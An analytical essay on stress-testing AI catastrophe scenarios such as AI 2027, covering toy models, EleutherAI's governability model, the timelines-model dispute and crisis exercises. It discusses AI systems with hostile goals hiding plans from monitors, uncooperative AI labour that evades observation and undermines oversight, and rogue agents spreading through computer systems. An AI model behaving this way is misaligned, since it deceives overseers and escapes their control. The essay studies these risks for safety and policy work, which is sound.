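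Most of these premises are matters of degree. Suppose a hostile plan requires ten messages and people can read a random 20% of them. The chance that they read at least one is

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%,

so partly readable reasoning might be nearly as useful as fully readable reasoning. If the AI can choose which messages people are able to read, the chance could be close to zero. A yes-or-no premise can't represent either case.

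The example also leaves out people's responses to warnings. Suppose we add a sixth premise, that developers act on the evidence they find, and assume that hostile goals always lead to a loss if they don't. There are then 64 futures, and 23 end in a loss. In 16 of those 23, developers ignore the evidence, and the architecture makes no difference because readable reasoning helps only if someone is willing to stop over what they read.

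A serious model would also need evidence for each link, such as how often shared memory helps AIs hide something. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, recommend setting out the causal steps from a hazard to the harm, then estimating the likelihood and severity of each step. They found that most existing work does only one of the two. Developers mainly publish measurements of what their models can do, which are inputs to a risk model but don't show how likely harm is. Touzet and colleagues suggest adapting established tools, including fault trees, and asking experts for estimates in a structured way. They also stress that analysts should account for dependence between steps, which is the weakest part of Ana's and Ben's calculations.

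### The closest study so far

Nobody appears to have run the full test on an AI catastrophe scenario. The nearest published work is probably *dynamical models of ai governability*, from the AI research group EleutherAI, which includes a comparison with *AI 2027*. EleutherAI modelled the AI labour that builds the next generation of AI as partly cooperative and partly uncooperative. Uncooperative labour undermines human oversight and tends to pass the same behaviour on to later systems.

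Uncooperative labour grows in two ways. It reproduces itself, and cooperative labour accidentally produces more of it, which EleutherAI calls leakage. Developers can fix only the misbehaviour they have observed, and the share they observe is

O = m / (m + e),

where m is the accumulated stock of monitoring methods and e is the accumulated difficulty of observing AI, including deliberate evasion.

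With EleutherAI's central estimates, the uncooperative share starts at 5% and settles at about 25%. It stops there because putting 25% into the equations gives about 25% back. Out of 100 units of AI labour, the 25 uncooperative units reproduce themselves, and about 6% of the other 75 leaks, adding nearly 5 more. Fixes catch about a fifth of those 30 units, leaving 24. Some of the caught work is thrown away, so total output falls to about 96 units, and 24 out of 96 is 25%.

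EleutherAI treats anything above 10% as high risk, a threshold it admits is somewhat arbitrary. It then looked for single changes that would keep the share below 10%. Halving leakage would be enough, and so would tripling the monitoring effort or fixing known problems about six times as fast. But even extremely fast fixes only reduce the share to about 8%, because nobody can fix a problem they haven't noticed. The value of faster fixes therefore depends on how much people can observe, which is an interaction like the one in the toy example.

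The size of the necessary change also depends on the starting point. When EleutherAI raised leakage to 90% to represent Agent-4, monitoring and fixing both had to become 30 times as productive to keep the uncooperative share just over 10%. EleutherAI based the 90% on the story's prose and says that 80% or 99% would have given very different results, so the 30-fold figure is only a rough illustration.

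EleutherAI also ran the model with many random combinations of its uncertain inputs, and 35% of the runs ended well. Like the 22% in the toy example, this share of runs depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs. EleutherAI included very high leakage rates in case alignment gets harder.

The runs also provided a possible warning sign, which is observed misbehaviour above today's level when AI labour first matches human labour. EleutherAI found that 29% of the runs with this sign ended well, compared with 60% of those without it. As a description of the good futures, the absence of this sign therefore has a density of 60%. The published percentages imply a coverage of only about a third, so most good futures would have set off a false alarm.

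EleutherAI used uncertain inputs with ranges, many runs and a threshold for a bad outcome, which covers much of what scenario discovery needs. It didn't search for combinations of inputs that explain the bad runs. More importantly for a test of deployment, the inputs are rates, and the model doesn't represent separate developers, the choice between release and in-house use, or shared memory. Readable reasoning could affect the results only by changing how much people observe.

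Someone could build on this by estimating how each architecture premise would change the rates. For instance, shared memory might help uncooperative behaviour spread, and a close race might reduce spending on monitoring. Evidence for those links would be hard to find. EleutherAI already has only weak evidence for several of its most important inputs, including how well uncooperative behaviour reproduces itself. Its equations also work best while uncooperative labour is a small minority, so they are least reliable in the futures where people lose control.

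### Maps, software and proposals

EleutherAI's *When AI builds AI, will we maintain control?* describes an interactive version of the model with a slider for every input and a map of which combinations lead to which outcomes. A sceptic can change a number they disagree with and see whether the outcome changes. The EMA Workbench, the software used in the biofuel tutorial, could automate the sampling and the search for boxes. The analyst would still have to write the rule that connects the premises to the outcome, which is the hardest part.

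MTAIR, a project that maps the main disagreements about catastrophic AI risk and how they depend on one another, is one place to look for possible links. Davidmanheim (2021) presented a preliminary version of the map in *Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR)* and described the aim of turning it into software for exploration and planning. The summary report, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022), describes a first software version that can include probability estimates. The map builds on an earlier diagram by Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah.

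An arrow in MTAIR's map means learning about one thing should change someone's estimate of another. It doesn't necessarily mean the first causes the second. Such arrows are enough to calculate what a person should believe, but testing a premise requires knowing what would happen if people changed it. For example, learning that a company keeps its model in-house might raise someone's estimate of the danger, because companies tend to withhold dangerous models, but releasing the model wouldn't necessarily make it safer.

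In *Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI Governance* (June 2026), Drescher proposed building an exploratory model for think tanks that work on AI policy, and knew of nobody doing this at the time. The model would generate tens of thousands of futures and find those in which a policy fails. Drescher's example is a crisis over Taiwan, where most of the world's advanced chips are made. China might blockade chip exports, blockade the supplies needed to make chips, or invade. The chip factories might be destroyed, defended, captured intact, or shut down because workers stay at home. That makes 12 combinations, without counting the ways the American or Dutch governments might respond.

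Drescher wants to test policies, whereas testing a catastrophe scenario means asking which premises its conclusion depends on. The same model could do both, as the toy example did. Drescher's proposal also includes preparing a response to each kind of failure and watching for warning signs, which makes it more practical than an academic exercise. The main doubt is whether think tanks would have time to use it, and Drescher recommends checking this before anyone starts.

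*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), also calls for more testing of this kind. It recommends that independent groups challenge the core assumptions of influential AI forecasts and publish how much the results depend on them. It also recommends that forecasters answer conditional questions, because a government that knows only that some event has a 20% chance of happening learns little about whether its own actions would change that chance. The review mainly concerns models of when advanced AI will arrive, but both recommendations apply equally well to models of whether people keep control of it.

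There is no agreed way to build such a model yet. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson and Raman, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, lists open questions about how to structure risk models, what to include, how to use evidence and how to check the results. So it would be risky for everyone to adopt the first model built. Drescher warns that think tanks using versions of the same model could all fail in the same way. If that model left out the release route, for example, they would all conclude that a close race doesn't matter.

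## What detailed stories add and what they hide

*AI 2027* is much easier to picture than a table of 32 futures, because it has dates, a leaked memo and a committee that splits 6–4. But each of those details is one more thing that could turn out differently in reality.

Suppose a story has ten steps, none of which affects the others. If each step has a 90% chance of happening, the chance that all ten happen is

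0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35%.

If each has an 80% chance, it is

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 11%.

So a writer can think every step likely and should still expect the story as a whole to be wrong.

But real steps affect one another, which can make a story likelier than the multiplication suggests. As an example, Lifland told AXRP that if AI automates all coding within a year, doing so must have taken less computing power and fewer new ideas than many people expected, so the next steps will probably be quick too. If two steps are independent and each has a 50% chance, the chance of both happening is 25%, but it rises to 40% if the first step makes the second 80% likely.

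A story's conclusion can also be more likely than the story itself. Suppose thirty mutually exclusive stories each have a 1% chance of happening, and all end in loss of control. The chance of losing control is then at least 30%, even though each story is very unlikely. Similarly, if a story has ten independent steps, each with an 80% chance, the whole story has about an 11% chance. But if its ending needs only three of those steps, the chance that all three happen is 51%.

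This defence of detailed stories has limits. A writer can easily claim that many other routes lead to the same conclusion without describing any of them. There are also many ways for people to keep control, and the probabilities of all these futures have to add up to 100%.

### How people judge detailed stories

Adding detail can make a story seem more likely while making it less likely. In 1983 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a woman called Linda, who had been a politically active student. They asked 142 students whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. Most of them (85%) chose the second, which can't be more likely because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

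Another of their experiments was closer to scenario writing. In 1982 they questioned 115 people at a forecasting conference, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. Another estimated the chance of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a suspension of US-Soviet relations that year. The average estimates were 0.14% for the suspension and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together. The invasion gave people a reason for the suspension, which made it seem over three times as likely.

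Tversky and Kahneman also found that people made this kind of error less often when asked for a count instead of a percentage. When asked what percentage of men in a health survey had various characteristics, 65% of students made the error, compared with only 25% when asked how many men out of 100 had them. This suggests that people may reason better about a set of futures they can count than about one future with a percentage attached.

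Granger Morgan and David Keith, who study energy policy, criticised the storylines behind climate scenarios on similar grounds in 2008. They argued that adding detail to a storyline makes it seem more probable and makes other ways of reaching the same outcome harder to imagine. None of the later SSP storylines, for example, combined a rich population with stagnant farming.

The evidence is mixed on whether writing several scenarios corrects this problem. In experiments published in 1993, Paul Schoemaker found that scenarios could lead people to widen the ranges they gave for uncertain quantities. He thought this worked by exploiting the error Tversky and Kahneman had found, because an extreme outcome seems more possible once there is a story leading to it. But Philip Tetlock reported in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment* that after experts had thought through several scenarios in detail,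 the probabilities they gave to mutually exclusive outcomes added up to more than 100%. Open-minded experts, who were otherwise the better forecasters, were especially prone to this.

Reading several scenarios can make people less sure of a single future while making every future on the list seem more likely than it is. Readers can partly guard against this by assigning probabilities to each scenario and to "none of these" so that they total 100%.

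The AI 2027 team knew that readers might take the story too literally. Lifland told AXRP that they wrote two endings partly because a single ending would have made them look more confident than they were. In November 2025 they added a note to the website explaining that 2027 had been their most likely single year for artificial general intelligence (AGI), while their median dates were somewhat later. The most likely year can still have a low probability, which is hard to show in a story where every event has a date.

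### What the detail is for

One of the two main reasons *AI 2027* gives for its detail is that describing the whole picture made the team "notice important questions or connections we hadn't considered". Lifland said people had often talked about "some sort of AI takeover" without working out what it would look like.

Writing a detailed story can raise questions that a table of premises would not, such as what the AI's goals are. An analyst filling in a table can enter "hostile goals: yes" without specifying those goals. The AI 2027 team had to decide what the AI in their story wanted, and realised that they didn't know. They wrote out several hypotheses, which grew into a separate forecast of AI goals, and used the most likely one in the story, though it may well be wrong.

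The other reason is that people can check concrete predictions later. Kokotajlo wrote a shorter AI scenario in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. According to *AI 2027*, that scenario got many things wrong but predicted models that reason step by step, broad controls on exports of AI chips, and training runs costing $100 million. The team chose which successes to list, but anyone can read the old scenario and compare it with what happened, which they couldn't do with a vague warning.

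A story's conclusion usually doesn't depend on the parts that people can check early. In *AI 2027*, for example, a correct forecast of training costs would be weak evidence about whether people will lose control of a model whose reasoning they can't read. People might not be able to check the prediction about control until it is too late for the answer to be useful.

A detailed story is also hard to correct. Lifland said the team could easily adjust the story's computing figures after writing it, but moving superhuman AI to 2028 or 2029, or making the final acceleration twice as slow, would have required extensive rewriting. So they made few such changes, even as their own estimates moved. By then the project had taken over a year, with three people working on it full-time. The amount of rewriting needed helps explain how an assumption can stay in a story after its writers have begun to doubt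 it.

### The dispute over the timelines model

The team published a computer model alongside the story to explain why they thought 2027 was plausible. It estimated when a company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task its best engineer does, much faster and more cheaply. In June 2025 a physicist who blogs as titotal published a long critique of the model. The team published a full reply, *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, in December.

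Much of the argument was about the curve that the simpler version of the model used to extend METR's measurements of AI time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task an AI can complete, measured by how long the task takes people. The curve started with 15-minute tasks, which AIs completed 80% of the time, and assumed that this length would first double in about four and a half months. In one variant, every later doubling took just as long. In the other, which the team called superexponential, each took 10% less time than the one before. Lifland gave each variant a 45% chance and left 10% for slower growth.

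If the first doubling takes T months and each later one takes r times as long as the one before, then n doublings take

T × (1 − rⁿ) ÷ (1 − r) months.

With T = 4.5 and r = 0.9, the total never exceeds 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months, however many doublings there are. The curve therefore reaches an infinite time horizon in under four years, wherever it starts. The table shows how long each variant takes to reach tasks of ten working years (about 20,000 hours), without the model's other adjustments.

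| Starting time horizon | Every doubling takes 4.5 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 6.1 years | 3.1 years |
| 15 nanoseconds | 19.5 years | 3.7 years |

With the superexponential curve, dividing the AI's starting time horizon by 60 billion delays the result by only about eight months. A forecast that depends so little on what AI can do today is clearly flawed. One could reasonably object that the comparison is unfair, because nobody would assume such rapid acceleration for an AI with a time horizon of 15 nanoseconds. But that means the forecast depends mostly on the 10% figure, which the original model treated as fixed.

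Titotal also drew six curves through METR's measurements and argued why each might be right. The curves' predictions for the arrival of the superhuman coder ranged from less than a year away to never. The team said they liked this part of the critique and agreed that many curves fit the data.

But they defended the superexponential curve and said they should have given it more weight. They argued that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, which only a superexponential curve can reach. They also think that an AI able to do a 100-year task needs few new skills to do a 500-year one, whereas going from one minute to five requires many. Lifland now gives the superexponential curve about a 90% chance of being right, with a wide range for how strongly it accelerates. He admits that the argument about skills is hard to state formally and that the results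 depend heavily on intuition.

In 2025 METR found that AI time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, but about every three and a half months from 2024 onwards. The faster figure rested on few data points. The speed-up could be the start of a superexponential curve or a change to a shorter but still constant doubling time.

The team did accept other corrections, and paid $500 each to titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson. The two critics had found several problems, and the team found a few more. With Lifland's inputs, fixing them all moved the median date for a superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of having one by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%. Fixing the mistake titotal had identified accounted for about nine months of the delay.

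These are large changes for a model that people were using to judge how urgent the problem was. The team replied that such revisions are normal in a new field, and that modelling plus intuition is better than intuition alone. They are probably right about that, but a 30% chance and a 55% chance could justify quite different plans.

### Changing the numbers or changing the structure

The original model ran many simulations with randomly chosen inputs, but every run used the same equations, and one of those was wrong. The model assumed that if AI made research twice as fast, progress would also be twice as fast. As Lifland explained to AXRP, this ignores the fact that research gets harder once people have made the easy discoveries. Trying more input values wouldn't have revealed the error, because it was in how the model combined them.

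The essay *The practical value of flawed models* describes how easily this happens. Before titotal's critique appeared, its writer had experimented with the code and set the chance of superexponential growth to about zero because the curve looked suspicious, but hadn't noticed how strange the curve was or found several of the other problems.

The team's newer model has a different structure. In its simplest form, research effort builds up a stock of past research, and the model uses two numbers to describe what follows. Each tenfold improvement in software efficiency multiplies research effort by 10^M, while the next tenfold improvement needs a stock 10^β times as large. Progress keeps accelerating if

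M > β.

If M is 1 and β is 2, for example, the stock has to grow a hundredfold while effort grows only tenfold, so each improvement takes roughly ten times as long as the last. If M is 2 and β is 1, each improvement takes roughly a tenth as long as the last. Any story that needs AI to improve explosively therefore depends on how M compares with β, and someone who doubts such a story can say which of the two numbers they disagree with.

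The forecasts have kept changing. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for a slightly weaker milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. The milestone is the point at which a company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Lifland and colleagues later changed the model again, and their dates became slightly earlier.

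Every version of the model outputs a date, so none of these revisions tests whether people keep control of AI. The original model had no inputs for shared memory, readable reasoning or who holds the weights. Its closest input to a deployment premise was the delay between a company's in-house and public models, which it used only to adjust the date. The two sides could have agreed on every number and still disagreed about whether a company with a close rival would shut down Agent-4.

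The dispute was still a small example of the independent testing that Sarma and colleagues recommend in their RAND review. They also want competing models with different structures, "red teams" that look for situations where the forecasts fail, and a shared record of each major model's assumptions, so that people can see why the results differ. In this case, volunteers did the review after the story had reached a large audience.

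In their review, Sarma and colleagues advise governments to use forecasts to structure scenarios instead of planning around a single date. They suggest treating advanced AI like a crisis over Taiwan, which defence planners prepare for without first agreeing on its probability. This makes sense for preparation, but planners still have to choose scenarios, and a vivid, well-known story could easily lead them to neglect the others. Sarma and colleagues also acknowledge that if the shortest forecasts are right, most of the research they propose would come too late.

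### Crisis exercises

Tabletop exercises are a compromise between a single story and thousands of computer runs. The organisers write the beginning, but other people make the decisions. *AI 2027* drew on about 25 such exercises and on comments from more than 100 people.

RAND's larger programme, Infinite Potential, had run 52 two-hour exercises drawn from nine crisis scenarios, according to Girven, using more than 1,400 hours of participants' time. He says explicitly that the aim is preparedness, not prediction. In one scenario, China announces a $200 billion project to build AGI within a year, while an American company claims to have built it already and asks the US government for help.

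*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of another scenario, each with different participants. The players act as senior officials advising the US president during a massive cyberattack. At first nobody knows who is responsible. About a week later in the game, they learn that uncontrolled AI agents are spreading through the world's computer systems, with no known motive.

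The players favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI for the attack. In a catastrophe story, the writer decides whether the government identifies the attacker in time. The exercise suggests that this premise is worth varying, and none of the six deployment questions covers it. Sarma and colleagues mention a similar result from exercises in 2024, where recommendations varied dramatically with how participants defined AGI and how much time they thought they had.

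Repeating an exercise with new players helps with a weakness of written scenarios, which is that the writers make every character's decisions. In *AI 2027*, they control all ten of the votes that decide the ending. Giving twenty groups of players the same evidence would at least show whether a 6–4 split is realistic.

But the four runs changed only the players, so they can't show how the AI's deployment affected the decisions. To test that, the organisers would have to give some groups a version with one leading company and others an otherwise identical version with three. This would take many runs, and even ten groups per version could be too few. Suppose seven out of ten groups voted to pause with one leading company, and only three out of ten did with three. If the number of companies made no difference, a gap at least that large would still appear about 18% of the time. RAND's 52 exercises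 average fewer than six per scenario, and Smith and colleagues leave the search for trends across runs to later work.

Players also can't discover what a misaligned AI would really do, because the organisers decide that. Exercises are therefore better evidence about people's decisions than about the consequences of those decisions. They are limited evidence even about decisions, because officials in a real crisis would have more than two hours and much more to lose.

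### From a story to a model and back

Stories and models partly make up for each other's weaknesses. A story can include connections that nobody has put into an equation but follows only one path, while a model can follow thousands of paths but leaves out whatever its builder didn't think of. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (Lempert, 2025) argues for using several models, continuing to learn, and combining analysis with public deliberation. This approach might have five steps when applied to an AI catastrophe scenario.

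1. Several readers separately list the story's premises, including those it never states, and agree on exactly what its conclusion is.
2. Analysts write at least two different rules connecting the premises to the conclusion, and run each rule on many combinations of premises.
3. They search the results for the combinations that decide the outcome, and note which of these survive a change of rule.
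4. Writers turn a few of the decisive combinations into new stories, particularly combinations where the original ending no longer happens.
5. Whenever a writer has to add an event to make a story work, the analysts consider adding that event to the model as a premise, and then run it again.

Most modelling exercises lack the last step. In the small model with five premises, people lose control if several equally advanced companies release hostile AIs, even if everyone can read the AIs' reasoning. Anyone writing that story would have to explain why people don't switch the AIs off after reading their plans. One possible explanation is that the companies have published the weights, so nobody can switch off all the copies. But the model has no premise about who holds the weights.

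The analysts could fix this by giving the release premise three settings: in-house use, public access through the company's servers, and published weights. If only published weights open the release route, people would lose control in 9 of the resulting 48 futures, and public access through a company's servers would no longer cause a loss of control by itself. The advice to companies would change from keeping their models in-house to keeping their weights private. The numbers are still invented, but by trying to write a story the analysts found a distinction that they could not have found by varying the original five premises.

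The readers in the procedure's first step may all miss the same premise, particularly if they have read the same few scenarios. Writers may reject an unfamiliar combination as implausible only because they can't think of a story for it, so the analysts should record rejected combinations and the reasons. The new stories may also seem more likely than they are, for the same reason that the invasion of Poland did. The procedure would be expensive, though the new stories could be a few pages long, since they only need to reveal missing premises.

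Perhaps the most serious danger is that the stories and the model come to agree when both are wrong. Writers who know what the model predicts can usually invent events that lead to that outcome, and analysts can then add those events to the model. Giving the same premises to writers who have seen neither the original story nor the model's result would make this less likely. If these writers reach different endings, the premises don't determine the outcome, however convincing each story is.
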